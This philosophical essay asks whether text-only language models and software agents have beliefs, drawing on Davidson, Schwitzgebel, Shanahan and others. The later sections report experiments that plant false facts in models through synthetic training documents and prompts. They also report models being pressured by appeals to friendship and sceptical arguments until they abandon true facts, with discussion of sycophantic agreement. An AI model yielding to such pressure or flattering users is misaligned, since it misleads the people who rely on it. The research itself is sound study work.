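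Davidson then adds a requirement that a strict behaviourist has to reject, which is that the speaker must have a history of contact with the world. Even if the object now says "That's a dog" whenever there is a dog in front of it, he thinks this is not enough, since engineers may have just given it sensors and a suitable program. He compares it with a person who learned the word "dog" entirely from "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't. That person's word applies to cogs, so he makes a mistake when he uses it of a dog, although he is disposed to say just what everyone else says. A computer that has never had anything to do with dogs or cogs would mean nothing by the word. In the next essay in the book, lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical double of Davidson. The double seems to recognise his friends and speak English, but Davidson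 holds that it has no thoughts, because it has never learned anything from the world.

A behaviourist must say that the double believes whatever Davidson believed, since their dispositions are the same, so the example won't persuade anyone who thinks that belief consists in dispositions. History could still matter to a behaviourist as evidence, because knowing how a machine acquired a response helps to predict when the response will fail. Davidson does not rule out a thinking computer, but he expects that it would have to resemble a person physically in important ways, and that people would have to observe it long enough to see some of its history.

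A text-only model also has a history, but it is a history of exposure to text. *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* (Akoğlan 2024) concludes that sophisticated language models challenge Davidson's objections without overcoming them. Davidson is more favourable to such models when he says that you don't know a person you have never seen, talked to "or corresponded with", which suggests that letters can be a way of having dealings with someone. But he was presumably thinking of letter-writers who also had dealings with other things.

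### Thinking without contact

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that nobody can think about Plato without some causal link to Plato. He imagines Robo-John, a machine that behaves exactly like a man called John but was formed by chance in a sandstorm. When Robo-John produces the sentence "Plato was wise", it isn't referring to Plato. Kuczynski denies that this shows Robo-John does not think. Without causal links, it lacks some concepts, but it may have others.

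Kuczynski's main example is a living brain in a vat that receives the same nerve signals as an ordinary person's brain. It cannot think about Socrates or water, but it can dream, and it would be as good at mathematics as a twin with a body. Kuczynski thinks it would also have the concept of a leg, because having that concept means knowing what legs do. And it could grasp purely existential propositions, which are about the existence of some kind of thing rather than about any particular thing, such as that there is a creature with pointed ears chasing a creature with floppy ones.

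Kuczynski's brain in a vat is a good objection to the claim that there can be no thought without contact with the world, but it gives only limited support to the idea that a text-only model thinks. We readily agree that the brain thinks because Kuczynski stipulates that it is just like a normal human brain. A language model differs from a human brain, and Kuczynski leaves open whether a machine like Turing's thinks. He also takes Turing to be explaining what thinking is, not what would be evidence of it, so he doesn't address Davidson's point about what an interrogator can find out.

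Davidson could reply, as he argued about the dog and the oak, that having one concept requires having others. A computer may print that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays, but he says it does not know this, because it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He adds that engineers could in principle supply all this information. Today's language models can say a great deal about flights and Tuesdays, so the timetable computer's ignorance is no longer a good reason to deny them beliefs. On his view, they still lack a history of learning from flights.

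If Kuczynski is right, lacking causal contact with things counts against different beliefs than lacking a body does. Cobalt is a kind of stuff, like water, so on this view a speaker with no causal link to any cobalt could have no beliefs about it, even though such beliefs seemed an easy case for a text-only model because they involve so few bodily dispositions. That speaker might still have beliefs about prime numbers, or even about legs, though legs are much more involved in bodily action.

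### The octopus and the catapult

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller devised a thought experiment about this problem in 2020. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) retell it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, two people on separate islands send each other messages through a cable, and a hyperintelligent octopus listens in. The octopus has never seen a tree, but it learns the patterns of messages that contain the word "tree" and becomes good at imitating one of the islanders. Then the other islander invents a catapult and starts to talk about it. The octopus is supposed to fail at this point, because it has no earlier messages about catapults to go by and cannot look at one.

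The failure could be giving bad answers or not knowing what a catapult is. People can test a language model's answers by making up a gadget, describing it, and asking what would go wrong if it got wet. If the model answers well, sceptics can still say that it doesn't know what the gadget is, but they can no longer cite its answers as proof.

A human reader who has never seen a catapult can understand a description of one because she knows what wood, rope and stones are. The description would help the octopus in the same way if it knew what those things were. If it didn't, then it didn't understand the islanders' earlier chat about trees either, even though it imitated them perfectly, so the catapult's newness only revealed a problem that already existed.

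In 1990, Stevan Harnad named this general problem the symbol grounding problem: how can symbols have a meaning for the system that uses them, and not only for the people who read them? A shop till, for example, has a key marked "apples". The shopkeeper knows what apples are, but nothing in the till connects the key with fruit. Programming the till to print "fruit" when somebody presses the key would only connect one symbol with another. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, notes that grounding in Harnad's sense comes through perception. A language model's symbols are grounded only indirectly, through the people who wrote the training text.

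Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a capable enough reader can form hypotheses about what produced the text. Physicists learned about particles they could not see by asking what would explain their instrument readings, and an octopus could ask what sort of world would lead islanders to write such messages. They admit that there is little direct evidence of language models doing this. The closest evidence they cite is a 2024 study by Shai and colleagues, who trained models on sequences of symbols produced by processes with hidden states. Although the models were given only the symbols, the researchers found patterns of activity inside them whose geometry matched the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states.

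They also describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick on GPT-3, a text-only model. The researchers gave it a few examples that paired names of reddish colours with the three numbers computers use to encode a colour. It could then match names of blues to their numbers. So the model seems to have learned from text how colours relate to each other, and a few examples were enough to link those relations to a numerical scale.

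These results show that a system can recover the structure of something hidden from what that thing produces, but not that the system knows what the thing is. As Goldstein and Levinstein concede, several different networks of properties could have the same structure. The octopus might correctly conclude that the islands contain things that grow, which people burn and can tie stones to. In Kuczynski's terms this would be an existential belief, and the octopus could have it without contact. It is less clear whether it would be a belief about trees in particular. Goldstein and Levinstein don't take a position on whether the octopus can represent the catapult.

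### Inheriting a reference

A different reply is that a text-only model is indirectly connected to trees and cats. Cats caused people to write about cats, and that writing shaped the model's internal states related to cats. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a causal connection doesn't have to run from the thing to its representation. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm even though neither causes the other. A fall in air pressure causes both.

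Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, develop this reply using externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Suppose Luke, who is taking a logic class, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved it. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He has said something false about Peano, even though his one substantial belief about him is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about Peano or anyone else.

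Luke's beliefs can't explain why his word refers to Peano, and he has never met Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen's explanation is that he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man. The idea comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who described a chain of speakers passing a name from one to the next. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, emphasise that someone late in the chain need not know what is at its start. People also rely on experts to settle what their words refer to, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech.

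If this is right, the octopus argument requires too much of a speaker. A model trained on the sentence that Luke read has picked up a word that already had a history. Whether the model's use of "Peano" refers to Peano depends on whether it belongs to the linguistic community, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave that open. They consider the objection that a member must intend to use the word as others do. Few people think consciously about their linguistic community, so any such intention must be simple enough for small children to have. They suggest that a model might have it too, but grant that someone could insist that it would need consciousness or goals of its own.

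Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think intentions matter much more. If Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose she thinks it is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Most people would say her statement is false, so its meaning depends on what she intended, even if her listeners understood it differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such intentions, so there is no fact about which kind of bat their sentences are about. They extend this to all words, because a speaker's intention also determines which language's conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English.

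They accept that a speaker can sometimes borrow someone else's intention. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind the speaker meant, her words mean whatever that speaker meant. This does not help a language model much, because it learned "bat" from many writers who meant different things, and it isn't repeating any one of them.

The argument depends on the premise that models lack intentions, which a behaviourist will want to test. If a model writes that a bat is stuck in the window, we can ask it whether the bat is likely to bite and whether it would be safe to pick up with bare hands. For a behaviourist, a consistent tendency to answer as someone talking about the animal would, and to correct a user who mentions cricket, is a large part of meaning the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that models cannot intend to refer to things because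 they have learned only from text. But Luke has learned about Peano only from text, so they would need to explain why his other dealings with the world make the difference.

None of this shows that a model believes what it writes. The words in an encyclopaedia and on the photocopy refer by the same kind of chain. Mandelkern and Linzen say that they are asking about the model's words, and that whether the model itself refers to anything is a separate question.

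### A name nobody had used

Lederman and Mahowald look for a case in which the model's words could not have inherited their reference from human writing. They call meaning "basic" when it comes directly from a writer with beliefs, desires and intentions, and "derivative" when it depends on such a writer indirectly, as the meaning of a photocopy does. Even a sentence that nobody has written before can have derivative meaning. If a simple program swaps the names in existing sentences and produces "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the names and the sentence structure both come from human writing. They argue that a language model likewise takes its words from people, and that it produces intelligible sentences because it was trained on intelligible ones. So far, the model could do all this without having beliefs, just as a library contains meaningful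 sentences without having beliefs.

A newly invented name is harder to explain. When asked to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person, and state facts about them without revealing who it was, GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who had a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the model can't have copied the reference from its training text.

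Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the reference might depend on someone else's intentions. One candidate is the people who rated the model's answers during training, but models without that training could probably also do the task. The makers of the model might have intended its words to mean something, but it would be odd if the same model produced meaningless text just because another team had built it for a different purpose. The user's intentions cannot be essential either, since the instructions might have been generated at random. Lederman and Mahowald find the last candidate, the reader, the most promising, and Cappelen and Dever have developed a theory along these lines. But a reader can make equally good sense of a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand, even though that sentence means nothing.

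A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explanation would also predict how the model would answer further questions about her. For an interpretivist, the success of such an explanation is evidence that the model has that intention. So Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretivism might be true should become somewhat more confident that language models have beliefs.

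This example only weakly supports that modest conclusion, because most of the facts about Starlight also fit Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and went to the guillotine on the same day. A single description can't show whether the model had Robespierre in mind. If it did, its later answers should fit him and not Saint-Just, however often one repeats the questions from the same point in the conversation. If they sometimes fit one man and sometimes the other, the model probably had no settled intention about whom it was describing.

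Their second example, which is more interesting for a text-only model, is a model that draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, invents names for its parts, and then describes the picture using those names. They assume for the sake of argument that models can do this reliably. The model has access to what it is describing, because the picture consists of text. A user can see the same picture, change a line of it, and check whether the model's description changes to match. This comes close to what Davidson wanted the interrogator to be able to do. A user can do the same with a poem or a list that both parties have in front of them. So even if a text-only model can't have beliefs about cats, it could still believe that the second line of a poem is longer than the first.

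### Checking words against the world

Shanahan's argument is about belief, and he takes no particular stand on whether a model's words have meaning. He imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and then asking BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model. Both answer "Burundi". Bob can look at a map, ask somebody who knows, or think it through, and he can change his mind if he turns out to be wrong, but BOT can do none of this. Shanahan thinks that something can have beliefs about the world people share only if it can update its beliefs in light of evidence from that world.

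Shanahan separates the underlying model from the program built around it. The model predicts which words are likely to come next, and knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "the country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is. A model can also predict "little star" after "Twinkle, twinkle", but that does not amount to knowing a fact about the world. Shanahan considers it a category mistake to say that the model itself has beliefs. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole program has them, but for one as simple as BOT his answer is no.

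The first part is less convincing than the second. The fact that a system predicts words does not show that it could do so without knowing any geography. The requirement about evidence is better because it rules out an encyclopaedia, which contains the fact about Burundi but does not correct a mistake when someone points it out.

The evidence may not have to come through the senses. Shanahan's list of ways to check a claim includes reading Wikipedia and arguing with one's peers. He accepts that talk of beliefs becomes more compelling when a system regularly consults outside sources, but warns that such a system would still be very different from a person. Adding pictures would not necessarily help, because a model that labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to a kennel that often appears in photographs of dogs. Shanahan is also cautious about robots whose language comes from a model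 trained only on text.

Mandelkern and Linzen's last example is a useful test of how much contact with the world belief requires. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only link to the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen use him to show that an isolated speaker's words can refer, but it seems just as natural to say that he believes things. Although all his evidence is text, he can compare what different people tell him, ask one of them about another's claim, and give up an idea when the reports contradict it.

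A behaviourist can't credit Izzy with beliefs simply because he is human, though Davidson noticed that we take this shortcut with strangers. If Izzy's beliefs consist in how he handles messages, then a model that handled them the same way would also have beliefs, even though it had never seen a glass or a dog. To do so, it would have to change its answers when a correspondent gave it good evidence, and keep to them when someone merely insisted that it was wrong.

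## A text-only model tested for stable answers and inferences

If dispositions to speak are enough for belief, an examiner can find out whether a text-only model believes something by questioning it. It is hard to know what to ask and how many wrong answers to allow, but Schwitzgebel offers a fairly explicit guide. He wrote it for belief*, which leaves out consciousness, but a behaviourist who counts only speech could use it for belief itself.

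### Schwitzgebel's five conditions

A language model has the belief* that P, on this account, if it meets roughly the following conditions:

1. When someone asks it directly about P, it consistently outputs P or something to the same effect.
2. It frequently outputs P when P bears on something else it is writing, for instance when P supports the answer to a different question.
3. It rarely outputs a denial of P, a profession of ignorance about P, or a denial of something that plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*.
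4. When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes it easier to output Q later.
5. All of this stays fairly stable unless someone presents new evidence against P.

Words like "consistently" and "rarely" don't specify exact frequencies, and Schwitzgebel thinks they shouldn't. Personality traits are equally vague, since nobody can say how many parties a person must enjoy to be an extravert. He recommends ascribing a belief* when the ascription is good enough for the purpose at hand.

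A model could meet the condition about direct answers by reproducing a memorised sentence. Meeting the conditions about use and inference that way is harder, because an examiner can make up questions that nobody has written down before.

### Paris and cobalt

Schwitzgebel's two examples are that Paris is the capital of France and that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table.

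To check the direct answers about Paris, an examiner would ask the question in several wordings and languages, and would also ask whether the capital is Lyon. Moore, Deshpande and Yang ran similar tests in 2024, rewording, translating and reformatting the same questions. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) report in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* that the models of that time were reasonably consistent on simple factual topics and less so on controversial ones. The question about Paris should be among the easiest of the factual ones.

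The question about cobalt was harder for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. In a paper he was writing on 11 March 2025, Schwitzgebel says that the model sometimes got it right and sometimes wrong. In the answer he reproduces from that day, the model first named iron, then wrote that the element two places along would have atomic number 27, "which is iron". It then listed manganese as 25, iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt.

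The condition about use requires the model to apply the fact when nobody has asked for it. If a user asks where a new ambassador to France should look for a flat, the model ought to suggest Paris. A comparable question is how many more protons a cobalt atom has than a manganese atom. The answer is two, because each step to the right in the periodic table adds one. Claude's muddled reply listed the correct atomic numbers, which were enough to work this out, but it had written "iron" before the list. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers should be less prone to this slip.

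That reply also breaks the condition about denial, since naming iron amounts to denying that the element is cobalt. With Paris, a model could break the condition by saying "The capital is Lyon", or by saying that the French capital does not stand on the Seine. The second statement denies something that follows from two facts the model otherwise gets right, that Paris is the capital and that Paris stands on the Seine.

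To test inference, the examiner could ask whether the capital of France is further north than the capital of Spain, which requires knowing both capitals and their positions. For cobalt, the examiner could mention that manganese is in the seventh column of the periodic table and ask for cobalt's column, or reverse the original question and ask which element is two places to the left of cobalt. The reversed question tests for a weakness that Goldstein and Levinstein mention. Berglund and colleagues reported in 2024 that models that handle a statement of the form "A is B" can fail on "B is A". People who know where cobalt is in relation to manganese seldom have trouble with the reversed question.

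In 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet the conditions. They made things up, retracted their claims and drew tangled inferences, and he thought it probably wrong to credit them with a belief* about cobalt. For widely shared knowledge, such as the capital of France, he found their stability and use of inferences excellent, and probably good enough for belief*. He also mentions that ChatGPT 4.5 would rank waffles above eggs on one occasion and below them on another. This example is weaker because someone who doesn't care which they have for breakfast will also give varying answers, which correctly show that they have no preference.

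The cobalt trial was informal and used a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. A current flagship model would very probably name cobalt every time, but that would meet only the condition about direct answers. Researchers have since tested how well a model connects one fact with others and how long it keeps to a fact when someone argues against it.

### Facts planted by training

Paris is a poor subject for testing inference because people have written so much about it. A model that says ambassadors to France live in Paris may be repeating a conclusion that people have already written down. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) partly avoided this problem in *Believe It or Not* by giving models false facts, about which there was little or no human writing to copy.

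They used 24 such facts and, in the main experiments, put them one at a time into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others were technical falsehoods that sound right, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. A few were absurd to anyone who knows some physics or history, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square).

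Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of planting a false fact in a model. The first was to state it in the model's instructions, using the most effective of twenty prompts written to be as convincing as possible. The second was to edit the numbers inside the model that seem to store the original fact. The third was to train the model further on 40,000 ordinary web pages mixed with 40,000 documents that took the false fact for granted. Another model had written the latter, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers.

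The clearest example is the planted fact that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F, when they normally use about 350 °F. The researchers then asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, without mentioning oven temperature, or asked for a rough estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Both the instructed models and the trained models used the planted facts when answering questions like these, while direct editing mostly failed. In one case, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

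This is good evidence of inference, but it isn't conclusive. The 40,000 invented documents described worlds in which the fact held, including some of its consequences, so a few may well have discussed burns in bakeries. Slocum and colleagues found that variety among the documents did much to make a planted fact affect a model's answers to new questions. Variety may help a model draw conclusions, or more varied documents may already contain more of those conclusions.

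The researchers then tested whether the models would keep the planted facts when challenged. They told a model that its training had included something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. They showed it a passage containing the planted fact and asked what was wrong with it. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue with it for four turns, pointing out contradictions. Models that had only received the fact in their instructions often gave it up. The trained models mostly kept to it and often tried to persuade Claude, though they were less firm about the absurd facts.

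Giving a model longer to think made little difference. The researchers tested six facts planted in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and encouraged it to reflect critically for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model rarely changed its position partway through. In one case it noted that 350 °F is the common advice but still settled on 450 °F.

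These results help a behaviourist distinguish two kinds of model that look the same in a single answer. A model that has only been instructed to treat 450 °F as correct will give that answer and even reason from it, but stops when someone objects, much like a person going along with a supposition. *Believe It or Not* also reports measurements of the models' internal states, but their answers alone are enough to show the difference.

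*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a later attempt to make models believe facts stated in their instructions by training them on 200 to 500 invented documents per fact. Instructions stating the fact came before each document. This worked better than telling the fact to a model without this training, but the answers still did not survive push-back over several turns. It also did worse than the comparison method, which trained 25 separate models on 10,000 documents each.

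Some planted facts were in-between cases, like Juliet's belief in equality. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. The model partly met the conditions about use and inference but failed the one about denial.

### Arguing a model out of Madrid

Sokol and colleagues tried to argue models out of five facts: Madrid is the capital of Spain, the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. They were interested in "core beliefs", which people protect even when they cannot answer an argument against them, because so many other beliefs depend on them. They admit that the fact about Madrid is the least central of the five, but nobody had to plant it, and it is about as well known as the one about Paris.

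They began each conversation with the corresponding falsehood, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. After the model rejected it, they pressed the model with prompts from a set of twenty, none of which offered evidence about Spain. Some prompts appealed to friendship and trust. In others, they told the model that it was only repeating its training data and had no way to check that data. The rest used the model's earlier concessions against it or criticised how it argued. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment, but not if it only answered hypothetically or admitted that it lacked certainty.

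The first eight models, all available by October 2025, included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eight gave way, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. Some, including Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner, accepted Barcelona after agreeing that friends should trust each other.

In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test on eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Several withstood the appeals to friendship and the user's threats to end the conversation, and explained what was wrong with the argument. All eight eventually gave way, usually to the more philosophical prompts. They would grant that their confidence only reflected their training, then accept that they could not rule out any particular claim, and finally withdraw their assertion of the fact.

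These findings show that a model can give way, but not how often it does. The researchers held five conversations for each model and fact, and counted the model as giving way if it did so in even one. They also counted suspending judgment together with endorsing the falsehood, although a student who suspends judgment about the Moon landings after a seminar on scepticism does not believe they were faked. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The successors they tested are no longer the newest models, and Anthropic has since described training Claude Opus 4.7 on examples designed to stop it yielding when users push back.

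It is also unclear how to interpret cases where the model gives way. One prompt instructs the model to drop every caveat and state plainly, as "shared ground", that the fact is false. Language models are trained to follow instructions, so a model that then writes "The Earth is flat" may only be complying. After GPT-4o wrote this, it described a sun circling overhead like a lamp in a vast room. Sokol and colleagues suggest that the claim had influenced its later outputs, as human beliefs do, but they allow that the model may have been reasoning from a supposition. The passage will look like fiction to most readers.

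An examiner could test this by asking mundane questions later in the same conversation, such as how long it takes to fly from Sydney to Santiago, or why it is night in Tokyo when it is day in London. If the answers assume a globe, the model was going along with the user, but if they assume a flat Earth, something more has changed. Schwitzgebel's conditions about use and inference require questions of this kind, but Sokol and colleagues mainly recorded whether the model kept to the fact itself. The experiments on facts in the instructions give some reason to expect that a claim adopted in conversation would be shallow and that slight pressure the other way would remove it.

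Even so, the Madrid results limit what one can say about Paris. If a model denies a fact only after several turns of determined pressure, its disposition to affirm that fact is fairly stable in ordinary use. For the purpose of planning a holiday, one can safely say that the model believes* Paris is the capital of France, but that description does not reliably predict whether it will hold to this through a long and manipulative conversation.

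### Changing an answer for good reasons

Schwitzgebel's last condition excuses a change of answer when there is new evidence, but does not require one. Shanahan's standard is stricter because a believer must be able to update its beliefs, and some of the models with planted facts did not meet it. Most of them kept defending the planted facts in the debate, even though their opponent was right and pointed to real contradictions. However, they had been trained on tens of thousands of documents supporting those facts, and the debate gave them only four turns of argument against them.

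Wilie and colleagues tested in 2024 whether models revise a conclusion when new information calls for it. According to Sokol and colleagues' summary, even large models performed near chance, changing some answers too readily and failing to change others when they should have. Those models are now old, so the result is a poor guide to current ones, but the design is the right one. It checks for both mistakes, whereas a test that only applies pressure rewards a model that never changes its answers.

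The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that anyone who cannot change a belief in response to strong evidence does not believe it. This could seem to rule out language models, because the numbers set in training do not change while someone is using the model. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model still learns within a conversation, since it answers later questions differently after it is given a few examples or a correction. It does not carry this over to the next conversation, but people also forget what they have learned.

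### Models that took only text

Sokol and colleagues used only typed conversation, through the companies' programming interfaces, so their results concern linguistic dispositions. Most of their models were not strictly text-only. Goldstein and Levinstein describe GPT-4o and Gemini as also processing images, as the leading commercial models now generally do. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, which Slocum and colleagues used, take only text. Their bakery questions and debates were purely verbal, but they also gave Llama some practical tasks with tools, which are better evidence about software agents.

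A model's ability to process images doesn't matter to a behaviourist who counts only speech. It matters more to the question of whether text alone is enough, because training on images may have helped the model answer in words. The experiments on planted facts are more relevant to that question.

### One unsteady believer or many steady ones

Shanahan and others pointed out in 2023 that small changes in the wording of a request can greatly alter what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Stalnaker's definitions require a single set of beliefs and desires that fits what the model does, and there may be no such set if the model behaves differently whenever somebody rephrases the request.

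One reply they suggest is that every conversation produces a separate agent. Someone who asks for a poem one day and a game of chess the next has dealt with two agents, and the chess-playing agent wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Each agent's skill at a difficult task is easier to explain if the agent has beliefs and goals suited to that task.

If each conversation is a separate agent and a million people ask about France today, a million agents believe that Paris is the capital, most of them for a few minutes. That may be acceptable. A more serious problem is that this reply could excuse almost any inconsistency. Suppose a model answers "cobalt" in six conversations and "iron" in four. Normally this would suggest that it has no settled belief. But if the conversations are separate agents, six agents hold one belief, four hold another, and none is inconsistent. Schwitzgebel's rule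 was to reject excuses that would let us ascribe any belief to anybody, and this one comes close to doing that.

A defender can repair the reply by asking what each agent would have said. All ten conversations began from the same blank start, so any of the ten agents might have answered "iron", and none had a steady disposition to answer "cobalt". Researchers can apply the same test later in a conversation by copying it at some point, putting the question to each copy in different words, and checking whether the copies agree. Even a short-lived agent then has to be consistent. But the reply no longer explains away the instability that prompted it, except where earlier parts of a conversation really have changed how the agent is disposed to answer. It also doesn't explain changes within one conversation, such as Claude's switch from iron to cobalt or a model giving in over Madrid.

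Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that the instability is only on the surface. A model may have a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and tell different people different things because different things please them. Its varying answers would then be evidence that it lies, not that it lacks beliefs.

The idea that models aim to please has some support. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that models tend to agree with a position the user has expressed, whether or not it is true, and the people who rated answers during training probably preferred agreement. The early cases in which models gave in to appeals to friendship also fit the idea. Claude's answer about cobalt doesn't, because Schwitzgebel had given no sign of hoping for iron. A goal of pleasing also doesn't explain why several of the newer models didn't give in when the user threatened to leave, though they may have had a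 different goal, such as giving correct answers.

This reply weakens the evidence for any particular belief. People can find out what a flatterer thinks by watching what he does when his patron is away. A text-only model can't be checked this way, because all it does is write responses to somebody. If its answers are unreliable because they are shaped to please the user, an examiner has to vary what would please the user and look for answers that stay the same. Without such a check, one could credit a model with any belief and dismiss every contrary answer as flattery.

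Chalmers has a more developed view of what has the beliefs, which he prefers to call quasi-beliefs. According to Congdon, the candidates Chalmers considers are the model itself, the machines that run it, virtual copies of the model spread over those machines, and the threads of individual conversations. Chalmers thinks we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation.

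The model in general is a poor candidate because it may be telling one user that it is playing black and another that it is playing white. The machines are also poor candidates, since one machine may work on many people's conversations and a single conversation can move between machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison with the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers around the world run the cart, but the shopper has one cart with definite things in it. A virtual thing of this kind is real, and so is the record of a conversation that determines what the model will write next.

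Chalmers's view is close to the reply that each conversation is a separate agent, but it adds an account of what unifies the agent. It works well for beliefs that arise in a conversation, such as that the user's name is Ann. It fits the belief about Paris less naturally, because every conversation starts with the same disposition to name Paris, which comes from training rather than the conversation's memory. On this view, each of a million threads believes it separately, but that description leaves out why they all agree.

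Memory also sometimes gives odd results. If a user edits an early message and continues from there, the original thread and the new one share a past but may come to disagree, as if one believer had become two. If a company replaces the model mid-conversation and keeps the record, the memory continues while many of the dispositions change. A behaviourist would have to say that the beliefs had changed too, even though nobody had presented any evidence. Congdon thinks the search for the right physical or virtual thing fails.

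A behaviourist may not need to choose one answer for every purpose. Saying that the model believes* Paris is the capital of France can mean that nearly any conversation with it will show the right dispositions, while saying that it believes* the user is called Ann can mean that only this conversation will. Confusion arises if someone switches between these meanings without noticing, for example by treating what the model conceded about Madrid in one long argument as what it generally thinks.

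### How consistent people are

Schwitzgebel warns against demanding too much consistency, because people are far from consistent themselves. They forget what they said an hour ago, fail to put two facts together, and deny under pressure what they would otherwise affirm. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had confidently given the same wrong answer. About a third of the participants' answers agreed with the actors', and around three-quarters of the participants agreed at least once. If one failure were enough to rule out a stable belief, as it was for the models, most of these people would have counted as having no stable belief about the lengths of the lines.

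Sokol and colleagues nevertheless expect that people would do better than the models on the test. A person who can't fault an argument that motion is impossible still believes that buses move. The researchers note that no model, when it gave way, kept the fact and admitted that it couldn't answer the argument. But this is true by definition, because a model that did so would not have given way. Some models seem to have done so for a while, since one of the researchers' prompts includes a complaint about a model that concedes the argument while keeping every practical consequence of knowledge. The researchers did not test any people, so the comparison remains a prediction.

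People are familiar with human inconsistency, which helps them judge how far a failure will spread. If Joe says there is no beer in the fridge because he is tired and distracted, his friends know roughly what else he will get wrong that evening. If a model gives up arithmetic after a conversation about whether it can really know anything, it is harder to tell what else it will get wrong. The same outward mistake can therefore be weaker evidence against a person's belief than against a model's, because people know more about how people fail.

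People can also easily show by their actions that they did not mean what they said. Someone who says "Fine, the Earth is flat" to end a tiresome argument will later book a flight over the Pole without hesitation, and his friends will conclude that he never meant it. A text-only model can only produce text, so the examiner can only keep asking it questions.

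## Language models that act through software

An examiner can observe a software agent's actions as well as its answers. If the agent reports that nobody uses a certain file any more, the examiner can see whether it then deletes the file. Since the agent acts through its tools but has no body, a behaviourist who requires bodily action in a shared world has to decide whether the body is essential or acting in a shared world is enough.

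### Booking a flight without a body

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight to Oslo. The agent compares fares on several websites, pays £140 and emails her the ticket. The airline now has one fewer seat to sell and the traveller has less money, just as if she had booked the flight herself. But having consequences is an easy condition to meet, since a thermostat's behaviour has them too.

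The agent also deals with other people. Another customer can take the last cheap seat while the agent is still comparing prices, and the traveller can write back that she wanted the later flight. Shanahan argues that human talk makes sense because people share a world with other language users, and that children learn to talk by interacting with that world and the people in it. A working agent takes some part in such a world, although it mostly learned its language elsewhere.

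Perception is harder to judge. An agent that opens a file can inspect the file itself, just as a model and a user could both inspect the picture made of keyboard characters. A programmer can change the file while the agent is working and check whether it notices. But the agent has only the airline's description of the aeroplane. It also finds out little that it hasn't looked for. Someone crossing a kitchen sees that the fridge is open without wondering about it, but an agent that never opens a folder may never learn what is inside.

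An agent that acts only through software has no body, and this still counts against it when the belief in question is about beer in a fridge. But deeds matter as well as words partly because they can contradict words and because they involve the things the words are about. Software actions can do both. If an agent describes a file as worthless and then makes three backup copies of it, the copying is evidence against what it said. A behaviourist could reasonably accept software actions as enough for beliefs about files, accounts and messages, but ask for more when the belief is about fridges.

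To delete a file, a language model outputs a short command, and another program carries it out. One might object that such actions are only more text, but a person who signs a cheque also only makes marks on paper, and the bank does the rest. The objection is more useful as a reminder of Shanahan's distinction between a model and the program built around it, since only the two together can delete a file. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends that anyone describing what a model can do specify both the tools and the surrounding program.

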